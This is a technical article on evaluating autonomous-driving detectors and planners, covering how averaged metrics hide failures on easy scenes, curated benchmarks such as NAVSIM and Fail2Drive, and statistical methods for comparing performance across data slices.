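A detection score that combines several groups can also hide poor performance on one of them. The nuScenes benchmark groups adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) reports that adults dominate the score for this class. When CenterPoint was trained on the separate classes, its AP on children was only 0.1%. Children are rare in the data and reflect few laser pulses, so this figure doesn't measure performance on easy cases alone, but the usual pedestrian score would not have revealed how poorly the model detects children.

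### How an average can hide lost easy cases

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects, of which 90% are easy. A company replaces its detector with one trained on more difficult scenes:

| Objects | Number | Old recall | Old misses | New recall | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 99.9% | 9 | 99.0% | 90 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 80.0% | 200 | 88.1% | 119 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.91% | 209 | 97.91% | 209 |

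Overall recall does not change, but the new detector misses ten times as many easy objects. If w is the share of easy objects, then

overall recall = w × easy recall + (1 − w) × hard recall

With w = 0.9, each point lost on easy objects cancels nine points gained on hard ones, so here a loss of 0.9 points cancels a gain of 8.1. Both detectors still do much better on easy objects than on hard ones, so neither has an inverted profile.

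A test set with the opposite mix would make the new detector look clearly better. If only 10% of the objects were easy, overall recall would rise from 82.0% to 89.2%. With no easy objects, recall would rise by the full 8.1 points, and the tenfold rise in easy misses would not show up in the results. The developer can find the problem by reporting recall on easy objects separately if the test set contains enough of them, but needs a different test set if it contains none.

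### Why empty roads barely count

A road with no cars, people or obstacles is about the simplest scene for a detector, but it has almost no influence on average precision (AP). A benchmark computes AP for each class by pooling the detections from all test frames and ranking them by confidence. An empty frame contains nothing to find, so it can't add a correct detection or a miss. If the detector correctly reports nothing, AP is the same as if the frame were not in the test set. If it reports a car, that false detection is pooled with those from busy streets.

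Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames, 50 of them empty. The other 950 contain 5,000 cars in total. The detector finds 4,500 of these cars and makes 500 false detections, spread evenly through its confidence ranking. Its precision is 90% at every level of recall up to 90%, so its average precision (AP) is 81%.

A faulty version of the detector also reports a car in every empty frame, with more confidence than in any of its other detections. Its best precision is now 4,500 out of 5,050, or 89.1%, and its AP falls by only 0.8 points, to 80.2%. In a benchmark that averages over ten classes, mAP falls by 0.08 points. If the 50 false boxes had the lowest confidence, AP would not change. In either case, the number of false detections per empty frame would rise from zero to one.

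### How curated test sets remove simple scenes

Some benchmarks go further and deliberately leave out simple scenes. The table compares how three of them choose their data:

| Benchmark | Source | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a Chinese dataset | Unusual objects in or near the vehicle's path | 1,500 scenes |
| NAVSIM | 120 hours of recorded driving | Frames where holding speed and direction works badly but the human drove well | About 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples |
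| Waymo's end-to-end dataset | Waymo's driving logs | Rare or difficult situations in 11 categories | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds |

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of the three, kept an object if it met two criteria. The object had to block the vehicle's path or be about to, and it had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one.

For ONCE, which has about a million scenes, they automated the first stage of the search:

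1. Remove the lidar points on the ground and group the rest into objects.
2. Project these objects onto the camera image as boxes, leaving out those that are very small or far away.
3. Discard boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and vegetation.
4. Run a detector trained on common classes and discard the boxes that match what it finds.

This left about 10% of the scenes. People then checked those and kept 1,057, roughly 0.1% of the original million. The other scenes in CODA came from KITTI and nuScenes, where the researchers used existing labels to find unusual objects.

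The last automated step in building CODA removes common objects that the detector already handles, so the dataset can't show whether a new detector has become worse at them. It also has no empty roads, because every scene contains at least one unusual object.

CODA's objects are rare, but many are probably easy to see. The search for them favoured objects near the vehicle, about 75% of the scenes have clear weather, and only 9% were recorded at night. The best standard detector still had an average recall of only 12.8%. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes that such detectors never learned to report, so the low recall mostly reflects unfamiliarity and is weak evidence about how visible the objects are.

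**NAVSIM** filters scenes by how hard they are to plan for. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a planner receives sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simplified simulation then gives the path a score between 0 and 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time gap, and C measures comfort.

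To find simple frames, the developers used a dummy planner that holds the car's current speed and direction. They removed every frame in which this planner scored above 80%, as well as frames in which the human driver's path scored below 80%, since these often had faulty labels. The filter cut the dummy planner's average score from 79% to 22% and raised the human driver's from 91% to 95%.

Suppose a car is driving along a straight, empty road, and the dummy planner scores 1. Another planner brakes because of a false detection and covers only half the distance, so it scores (5 × 0.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.79. The mistake lowers the score, but NAVSIM would never test the planner on this frame because the filter removes it.

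The filter also applies to the training data, so a model trained on NAVSIM's standard set gets little practice at routine driving. The matching test set is unlikely to expose any resulting weakness. The developers trained some planners on an equally large random sample of ordinary driving but tested these on filtered scenes too. The standard sets remain in use. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that also process language, describes the same two.

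NAVSIM keeps some scenes that are easy to perceive. For example, a turn on a sunny, empty road passes its filter because the dummy planner, which holds its speed and direction, would drive off the road. The filter can also remove scenes that are hard to perceive, such as a frame with a barely visible pedestrian on the pavement, if holding speed and direction is safe.

Waymo's end-to-end dataset is the most selective. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected scenes using automated rules and an AI model that can interpret images. The rules flag situations such as pedestrians hidden by objects or bad weather, cyclists losing control, animals or debris on the road, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the total.

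Raters pick the moment when a critical event becomes visible and the car has begun to respond, and they grade three possible paths from that point. A model's score depends on how closely its path matches the better ones. The quieter seconds before the event aren't scored, so a model isn't penalized for braking needlessly during them.

Most of the driving in this dataset is also straight. Turns make up about 30%, lane changes 10.3% and joining a main road 1.7%. The rest includes hard braking and swerving as well as ordinary lane-following, so a high share of straight driving does not make a dataset simple. *WOD-E2E* also reports that training a model on these difficult scenes raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. The test used similar scenes, so it doesn't show how the training affected the model's routine driving. *HERMES* (2026) tests a more recent driving model on the same dataset.

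### What hard test sets reveal

Leaving out simple scenes can make a benchmark more useful for judging perception. On nuScenes, a planner without sensors could match those with them, so the scores were of little use for that purpose. Removing simple scenes fixed this in NAVSIM. On its filtered test set, a similar "blind" planner scored 65.6%, four models that used cameras or lidar scored 83.4% to 84.0%, and the human drivers scored 94.8%.

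The filtered set was less useful for ranking the four sensor-based models. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points, while training one of them, TransFuser, three times gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.56 points.

Developers can also evaluate models on the harder scenes in an ordinary test set. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) finds that models still differ clearly on left and right turns in nuScenes. It argues that the problem is the mix of test scenes and the metrics, not recorded driving data as such. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* likewise finds that VAD does well when driving straight but much worse in turns.

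Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, tested two models on NeuroNCAP, a simulated benchmark of near-collisions. SparseDrive crashed in 28.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%, although such models do well on standard benchmarks. Training each model on 50 artificial dangerous scenes, mixed with ordinary nuScenes data, cut these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%. NeuroNCAP alone could not show whether this training had harmed normal driving, but the team also tested both models on unmodified nuScenes scenes and found that they had largely kept their normal driving ability.

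In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the model had detected the other vehicle, so its planning was at fault in those crashes. A poor score on a hard driving benchmark is therefore weak evidence of poor perception.

Negative flips can go unnoticed on an ordinary test set too. *CorrectAD* describes a system that finds a model's failures and generates similar training scenes. After three rounds, the model failed in 14 nuScenes validation scenes, down from 22, but four of the 14 were new failures.

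### Familiar and altered roads in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in each pair share the same location, road layout and traffic. One route is ordinary or contains a situation that CARLA users commonly train on, while the other adds or changes one element. For example, a crossing pedestrian becomes an animal, or a parked car stands at an unusual angle. The 100 pairs cover 17 types of change, and the routes average 219 metres.

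Because everything else stays the same, a drop in score shows the effect of the change much more clearly than a comparison between two separate test sets. The researchers tested seven trained models and a rule-based expert program with full information about the simulated world. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a car commits infractions. The success rate is the share of routes a car completes properly. The table also includes scores on Bench2Drive, an earlier CARLA benchmark built from familiar situations.

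| Model | Bench2Drive driving score | Familiar driving score | Altered driving score | Familiar success | Altered success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
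| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Every trained model did worse on the altered routes, where success rates were on average 22.8% lower than on the familiar routes. The expert's result shows that almost all the altered routes were still manageable.

Fail2Drive's altered routes revealed a difference between SimLingo, which uses one camera, and TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar. Their driving scores were within a point of each other on both Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive's familiar routes, but TransFuser++ succeeded 6.1 percentage points more often on the altered routes. HiP-AD scored about the same as both on Bench2Drive but well below them on the familiar routes, so the altered scenes can't be the only reason for its lower Fail2Drive score.

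The size of the drop depended on what the change required of the model. The next table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate on the altered routes, with the relative change from the familiar ones in brackets:

| What the model has to do | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop for an unfamiliar object | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
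| Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Behave in an unfamiliar way | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |
| Carry on without reacting | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |

Some of the worst failures involved objects in plain view. When large, unfamiliar obstacles blocked the lane, the four models' combined scores ranged from 11 to 23. In one perception failure, TransFuser++ put no box around the obstacle, even though it was obvious in the lidar data. On another route, it detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

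These obstacles were easy to see but absent from the training data, so the failures show the effect of rarity, not an inverted profile.

The routes that needed no reaction come closest to testing simple scenes. Some had a construction site beside the road or in the opposite lane, and others had a crowd standing safely on the pavement. Most models carried on as normal, as they should have. TransFuser++'s combined score fell by only 2.2%, and HiP-AD's rose slightly.

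SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 were more easily distracted, and their average speed fell by about 10% on these routes. When a construction site stood to the right of the road, SimLingo slowed and prepared to move left, but usually continued in its lane. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre, as if the site were blocking its path. It also risked colliding with other vehicles by swerving widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, which it could have passed without leaving its lane.

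PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so faulty perception can't explain its swerves. Fail2Drive scores whole driving models, so separating missed objects from bad decisions requires examining the models' internal outputs. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that results from CARLA may not carry over to real roads.

The training data may explain the overreactions. In the current version of CARLA's standard scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the situation, so a model may learn to react whenever it sees one. PlanT 2.0 seems to have learned a similar shortcut from construction sites, where cones normally mean it has to change lanes. Training on more scenes with harmless pedestrians and cones might correct this, but Fail2Drive does not test whether it does.

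## How is performance compared across slices of the data?

To see whether a detector does worse on easy cases, researchers split the test data into slices and score each one separately. The calculation is simple, but a badly chosen slice or metric, plain chance or a hidden difference between the groups can all produce what looks like an inverted profile. A careful comparison has seven steps:

1. Define the slices before looking at any results.
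2. Fix the metric and the confidence threshold.
3. Count the objects in each slice and the drives they come from.
4. Compute the difference in performance.
5. Attach an interval showing how much of the difference could be chance.
6. Check for confounding, which means that some other property differs between the slices and also affects performance.
7. Repeat the comparison on new data.

### Defining the slices first

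Researchers who see a detector's errors before defining slices can choose slices to fit those errors. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) asked whether a lidar detector that keeps its false detections below a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, also does so in another, such as rain. To avoid fitting the slices to the errors, they fixed the conditions, limits and error probability in a dated record before computing any outcome. They also disclosed which analyses they added later.

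Slices are most useful when they describe something engineers can act on. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) define slices by properties such as occlusion and clothing colour, which they take from a description of the conditions in which the system should work. If the detector is weak on one of these slices, its developers know what data to collect.

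In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026), who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, asked a language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection. After reviewing the list, he kept six: night, pedestrians close to vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each condition has a weight reflecting its danger, and a frame's score is the sum of the weights that apply to it. He selected the 200 highest-scoring frames out of 1,000 camera frames for testing.

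All six slices describe hard conditions. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 scored zero and could not be selected. The "obvious" in the title refers to well-known dangers, so a team that wants to check simple scenes has to add slices for them.

In Hüger's results, the detector found 4.5% of pedestrians in a random sample of 200 frames and 12.7% in the high-risk set. Hüger warns against concluding that the detector does better on harder scenes. The tags for small, crowded or partly hidden pedestrians came from the detector's own output, so a frame in which it found nobody could not receive them. The selection therefore favoured frames where the detector had already found someone. This is another reason to define slices without using the detector under test.

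Labels from a separate model can also mislead. Suppose a detector misses 1% of unobstructed pedestrians and 20% of obstructed ones, and 10% of the pedestrians that a labelling model tags as unobstructed are obstructed. The miss rate in the "unobstructed" slice is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such errors. Let a be the share of "unobstructed" tags that are right, b the share of "obstructed" tags that are right, and e₁ and e₂ the miss rates measured in the two tagged groups. Then

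true miss rate, unobstructed = (b × e₁ − (1 − a) × e₂) / (a + b − 1)

If b is 0.8, e₂ is 16.2% and the formula recovers the true 1%. They estimate a and b by checking 60 samples per attribute by hand. The formula assumes that the detector does equally well on correctly and wrongly tagged pedestrians, but their experiments show that this isn't always true. For example, a blurred figure may confuse both models.

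### Why recall suits slices better than average precision

A labelled object belongs to one slice, but a false detection has no true distance or occlusion that would place it in one. The average precision (AP) for each slice therefore depends on how the evaluation divides false detections among the slices.

*VADet* (2024), which presents a lidar detector, criticises how Waymo's evaluation software scores slices. For each slice, the software counts every false detection that overlaps no labelled object, wherever it occurred. This lowers precision most in small slices, as in the earlier example of cars within 10 metres. If a detector finds 810 of 900 hard objects and 90 of 100 easy ones, and reports 100 objects that don't exist, its precision is 89% on the hard slice but 47% on the easy one.

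*VADet* instead gives each slice a share of these false detections in proportion to its number of objects. In the example, both slices then have a precision of 90%. On real data, moving vehicles in the Waymo dataset had an AP of 74.4% as a group. When the researchers split them into 11 speed bands, the weighted average was 64.7% under Waymo's rule and 74.4% under *VADet*'s. A weakness of *VADet*'s rule is that an empty road would receive no false detections because it has no objects.

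Recall avoids the problem, but a detector could achieve high recall by reporting pedestrians everywhere. It therefore helps to also report the number of false detections per frame or per kilometre, grouped by scene properties such as night, rain or an empty road. This would show when a detector reports a car on every empty road, a fault that barely changes AP.

Error rates are often easier to interpret per kilometre than per frame. For a car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 10 frames a second, one false detection per 1,000 frames means one about every 1.4 kilometres. Counting by distance also stops a long wait at a red light from dominating the result.

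Each slice should be evaluated at the detection threshold the vehicle would use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which a detector was trained on nuImages and tested on a different dataset. At its chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. A threshold tuned in familiar conditions therefore doesn't guarantee the same miss rate elsewhere. Using a separate threshold for each slice would hide this problem, unless the vehicle also changes thresholds with the conditions.

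Two slices can also have the same recall but different safety margins if the detections in one are barely above the confidence threshold. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests also reporting the average confidence of correct detections for each group.

### Could the difference be chance?

In an invented test, a detector finds 388 of 400 easy objects and 3,920 of 4,000 hard ones. Its recall is 97% on the easy objects and 98% on the hard ones, so it appears to perform better on the hard objects.

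The test objects are only a sample of those the detector could meet, so another sample would give slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. The Wilson interval works well when recall is close to 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of objects and z is 1.96.

| Slice | Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
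|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 388 of 400 | 97.0% | 94.8% to 98.3% |
| Hard | 3,920 of 4,000 | 98.0% | 97.5% to 98.4% |

The intervals overlap, and the data do not establish a reversal. The true recall could be 98% on both slices, or slightly higher on easy objects.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically clear, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference itself. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method puts easy recall between 3.2 points below and 0.4 points above hard recall. This range includes zero, so the conclusion is the same. It also includes easy recall being 3 points below hard recall, so the test doesn't show that the detector is fine on easy objects either.

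The easy slice causes most of the uncertainty because it has a tenth as many objects as the hard slice. If neither recall rate changed, about 1,400 easy objects would be enough to make the difference statistically clear. This assumes that the objects are independent, which is rarely true of driving data.

### Many frames, few drives

A parked car can appear in dozens of consecutive frames. A detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because the view has barely changed. All 12 misses in the easy slice could therefore come from one parked car, but the Wilson interval treats them as independent failures.

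Correlation between errors can make an interval much wider. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), which deals with estimating a vehicle's position, gives an example with 1,000 consecutive scans and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring errors. The average error would have an interval of ±0.06 cm if the scans were independent, but allowing for the correlation widens it to ±0.83 cm. Detection errors may be less strongly correlated, but treating them as independent would still make the interval too narrow.

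One solution is to resample whole drives, using a method called the bootstrap. With 20 drives, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 drives at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some drives will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the easy and hard objects from each drawn drive, and count them again each time that drive appears.
3. Compute recall on both slices and subtract one from the other.
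4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% form the interval.

Suppose each of the 20 drives contributes 20 easy objects, and all 12 misses come from one parked car in one drive. Easy recall is 100% in the roughly 36% of resamples that leave out that drive, and 91% in the roughly 6% that include it three times. The 95% interval for easy recall from resampling is 91% to 100%, compared with 94.8% to 98.3% from the Wilson formula. The resampling interval is wider because all the misses come from one drive, which is weak evidence about easy cases in general.

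*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this method on nuScenes. The dataset's 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, so the researchers resample whole scenes. When they compare two methods, they score both on the same resamples. *OccStress* (2025) also uses the same resamples for both sides when it compares clean sensor data with corrupted versions. This removes much of the chance variation, since a difficult scene affects both sides of the comparison.

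Even separate scenes may not be fully independent. Patel and Jung point out that several nuScenes scenes can come from one longer recording, with the same vehicle, day and weather. Resampling whole recordings would be safer, although the bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are very few recordings.

Patel and Jung tested whether the detector stayed within its limit on false detections in the new condition, and their results depended heavily on what they counted as an independent unit. When they treated each frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons showed that the detector either met or broke the limit, and the rest were inconclusive. When they treated each recorded sequence as one unit, only 5 comparisons were conclusive, and the detector met the limit in all 5.

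### When day and night reverse the result

A difference can be too large for chance and still have nothing to do with how easy the objects are. In another invented test, "easy" means near and unobstructed, whatever the lighting:

| Condition | Easy objects found | Easy recall | Hard objects found | Hard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99 of 100 | 99% | 855 of 900 | 95% |
| Night | 270 of 300 | 90% | 80 of 100 | 80% |
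| Total | 369 of 400 | 92.25% | 935 of 1,000 | 93.5% |

Overall, the detector does worse on easy objects than on hard ones, but it does better on easy objects when day and night drives are compared separately. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the detector does worse at night, and 75% of the easy objects are from night drives, compared with 10% of the hard ones.

We can compare the slices more fairly by giving both the same mix of conditions. If half of each slice came from the day and half from the night, recall would be 94.5% on easy objects and 87.5% on hard ones. However, splitting the data leaves fewer objects in each comparison. The 4-point gap by day is based on only 100 easy objects, so it could still be chance even if all the objects were independent. The 10-point gap at night is clearer.

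*Occlusion for Free* (2026) presents a score that estimates, from a single camera, whether something is hiding part of a pedestrian. In its KITTI test data, hidden pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2 metres, so the score might have been detecting distance instead. To check this, the researchers compared hidden and visible pedestrians within narrower distance bands.

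Within the distance bands, distance alone separated the two groups about as well as chance, scoring 0.46 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new score reached 0.89 to 0.93 for heavily hidden pedestrians, so distance doesn't explain the result. But the nearest band contained only 10 different heavily hidden people, seen 26 times, so its uncertainty interval is wide.

Matching slices on one property may leave others uneven. Patel and Jung left out night scenes when they compared rain with clear weather so that lighting would not differ too, but they caution that location and traffic still did. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts proposed that dense traffic could both hide objects and contribute to missed detections in other ways. A comparison of hidden and visible pedestrians might therefore partly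 compare busy streets with quiet ones.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. Distant pedestrians are hard to detect largely because they look small. If researchers compare near and distant pedestrians whose bounding boxes are the same height in pixels, they remove much of the effect they wanted to measure and may end up comparing nearby children with distant adults. They have to decide which properties are part of what makes a case easy and which are only correlated with it.

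### Correcting for many slices

Testing more slices makes a false finding more likely. Suppose a detector performs equally well on 20 slices and we test each at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one slice looks unusually weak or strong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The number of slices grows quickly when properties are combined. For example, distance, occlusion, lighting, weather and crowding, with three values each, give 15 single-property slices, 90 two-property slices and 1,023 slices in total. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing performance across subgroups, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many properties to combine. These limits remove the least reliable slices but still leave many tests.

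The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error level by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each test needs a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5% to count as significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the slices really performed equally. Patel and Jung give similar advice for a safety argument that relies on several outcomes at once.

This is strict and can hide real problems. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of false findings among all reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that satisfies

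p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is within its limit, and accepts that finding and all those before it. Suppose ten slices give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.040, with the other five above 0.1. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the method accepts the first four findings, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

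*PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, compares 23 models using resampling by scene and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Among the models ranked second to seventh, no model was clearly better than the one just below it. A published ranking of slices could be just as uncertain.

No correction can account for slices that someone tried and didn't report. If a reversal turns up during exploration, it is best to treat it as a hypothesis and test that one slice again on newly collected drives. The same applies to weak slices found by automatic search.

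### What limits pedestrian detection?

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested 21 factors, 17 from earlier research and four of their own, on six neural networks. The networks learned from more than 200,000 computer-generated images, and five of them also learned from CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street images. The tests covered pedestrians within 50 metres.

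A factor counted as performance-limiting only if it was strongly related to performance and a shortage of training examples did not explain the relationship. For example, low sun would not qualify if a detector struggled with it only because it had seen few such images in training. Recall was the only metric measured for properties of individual pedestrians.

Nine factors qualified:

- occlusion
- distance
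- the height of the pedestrian's box
- crowdedness, measured by how much the pedestrian's box overlaps other pedestrians' boxes
- the strength of edges in the whole image
- the strength of edges in the background
- the strength of edges along the pedestrian's outline
- fog
- wetness

Occlusion had the strongest effect. Brightness, contrast and truncation were among the factors that did not qualify.

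The definition of an easy case should account for how clearly a pedestrian's outline stands out from the background. Someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building is hard to see even if they are near and unobstructed, yet they would count as easy under a rule based on size and occlusion. If an easy slice contains many such people, its recall could be lower than expected even if training on hard cases did no harm.

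Bayzidi and colleagues chose the nine factors partly by looking at graphs, and included outline strength despite its low correlation with recall. They also recommend adding training examples before ruling out the other factors. More importantly, they assessed each factor separately. Crowded pedestrians are often partly hidden too, so we can't tell whether crowding or occlusion caused a miss by averaging over a large dataset.

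In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) tried to separate such factors. They tested three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on pedestrians in nuScenes. They first measured how strongly each factor on its own was related to misses. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict from all the factors together whether a detector would find each pedestrian. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much the forest relied on each factor.

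Occlusion, considered on its own, affected all six detectors. The performance of camera detectors also depended heavily on distance and apparent size. The performance of lidar detectors depended more on whether the pedestrian was moving, and they more often missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were walking. Yet a person standing still in the open looks like an easy case to us. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that posture may change how laser pulses reflect from a person, but standing people may also differ from walking people in where they are and how much of them is visible.

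In the combined analysis, movement remained important for two of the lidar detectors. For PointPillars, it mattered much less once the forest included the other factors, and the length of the pedestrian's box became the most important factor. Kuznietsov and colleagues stress that these results don't show causes, since different forests could predict equally well while relying on different factors.

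Weather had little effect, but nuScenes contains little bad weather, so we would need other data to know whether bad weather matters. The recorded weather stays the same throughout each of the 150 validation scenes. Across those scenes, the temperature never fell below 21.7°C, visibility was always at least 6.3 kilometres, and there was no heavy rain.

### Fixed tests of basic situations

A more direct safeguard is a fixed set of simple scenes that every new detector has to handle. Kognic, a data annotation vendor formerly called Annotell, proposed such tests in an undated article, *Common Sense*. The article argues that there is no clear threshold for an average score such as mAP above which a car is ready for the road. It borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a small piece of code must give the right answer before a program is released.

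The developers would choose important scenes from their ordinary test data and draw two kinds of rough area on each: areas where the system must detect an object, such as the car ahead, and areas where it must detect nothing, such as the clear road in front of the vehicle. Edges and ambiguous objects don't count. Because people choose only what a driver obviously needs to see, they can demand 100% recall.

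Annotell illustrates this with a street in Münster. A general-purpose model trained on COCO found most of the vehicles but failed because it missed some parked cars. The model was never meant for driving, so its failure isn't evidence of how real perception systems perform. Annotell reports no trial showing that such tests improve safety, and the company would profit if developers annotated more scenes.

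The idea is still useful for finding problems that average scores hide. Running the same scenes after every update would reveal negative flips, which here are easy cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Checking the areas where the system should detect nothing would reveal false detections on a clear road. A developer could add versions of each scene at night or in rain to see which condition causes a failure.

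A pass on a few scenes proves little, however. If a detector finds all 30 objects in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Patel and Jung give a formula for the number of independent units needed to show that an error rate is below a limit α, assuming no errors occur:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted probability of wrongly concluding that the limit holds. With a δ of 5%, the test needs at least 299 units for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. If we count each drive as one unit, the test needs hundreds or thousands of drives that include the situation, more than the validation sets of KITTI or nuScenes contain.

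Requiring a perfect score also becomes impractical as the test grows. A detector that finds 99.9% of easy objects has only a 37% chance of finding all of 1,000 independent ones. Developers can require a perfect score on a small set of basic scenes to catch obvious faults quickly, but for a larger set they need a fixed limit on the miss rate and a confidence interval around the result. They also need to keep some simple scenes out of training and replace them from time to time, or they will end up tuning the detector to the test.

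## Can software find the weak slices by itself?

A fixed list of slices covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Slice discovery methods instead search the test data for weak slices automatically. Most follow the same steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled test images and record its errors.
2. Represent each image or object as a vector (a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar content) or as a set of tags, such as "occluded: yes".
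3. Look for groups with similar content and a high error rate.
4. Describe each group in words.
5. Test the description on fresh data.

For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who build vision models at a technology company. The engineers usually formed a theory about what caused a model's errors, but they seldom checked it before changing the model, the data or the metric.

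### Grouping errors by similarity

Much of the recent work builds on Spotlight and Domino, two methods from 2022 that search for groups of similar vectors. Spotlight takes its vectors from the final layers of the model under test and finds regions with many errors. People then have to work out what the images in each region have in common. Domino takes its vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It groups images by both content and error, then picks a description for each group from a prepared collection of phrases.

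A high error rate alone doesn't make a group useful. If software put every failure into one group, the error rate would be 100%, but the developer would learn nothing new. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked how meaningful the groups were on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model they tested had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. Many of its errors were on photographs of people in hats, which it classified as "artifact".

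CelebA has reliable labels for properties such as hats, beards and glasses, so the researchers could calculate which combinations were the weakest. They compared each method's top slice with the five weakest true slices, measuring overlap as the number of images in both slices divided by the number in either.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Share of all the model's errors | Overlap with the five weakest true slices |
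|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31 to 0.32 |

Domino's top slice was too broad to suggest a single cause, and its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's top slice was narrower, but the researchers could not tell from the images what set it apart. Both methods could still find weaknesses that nobody had listed in advance, which a search over fixed properties can't do.

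### Searching combinations of tags

Tagging the images first makes each slice easier to understand. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, automate the process as follows:

1. A version of GPT that accepts images suggests attributes of the object, the background and the whole image. It also compares pairs of images and lists their differences. For detection, the prompts ask about features that could cause occlusion or badly placed boxes.
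2. GPT draws up a list of tags for each attribute, extends it using a sample of the images, and then tags the whole dataset.
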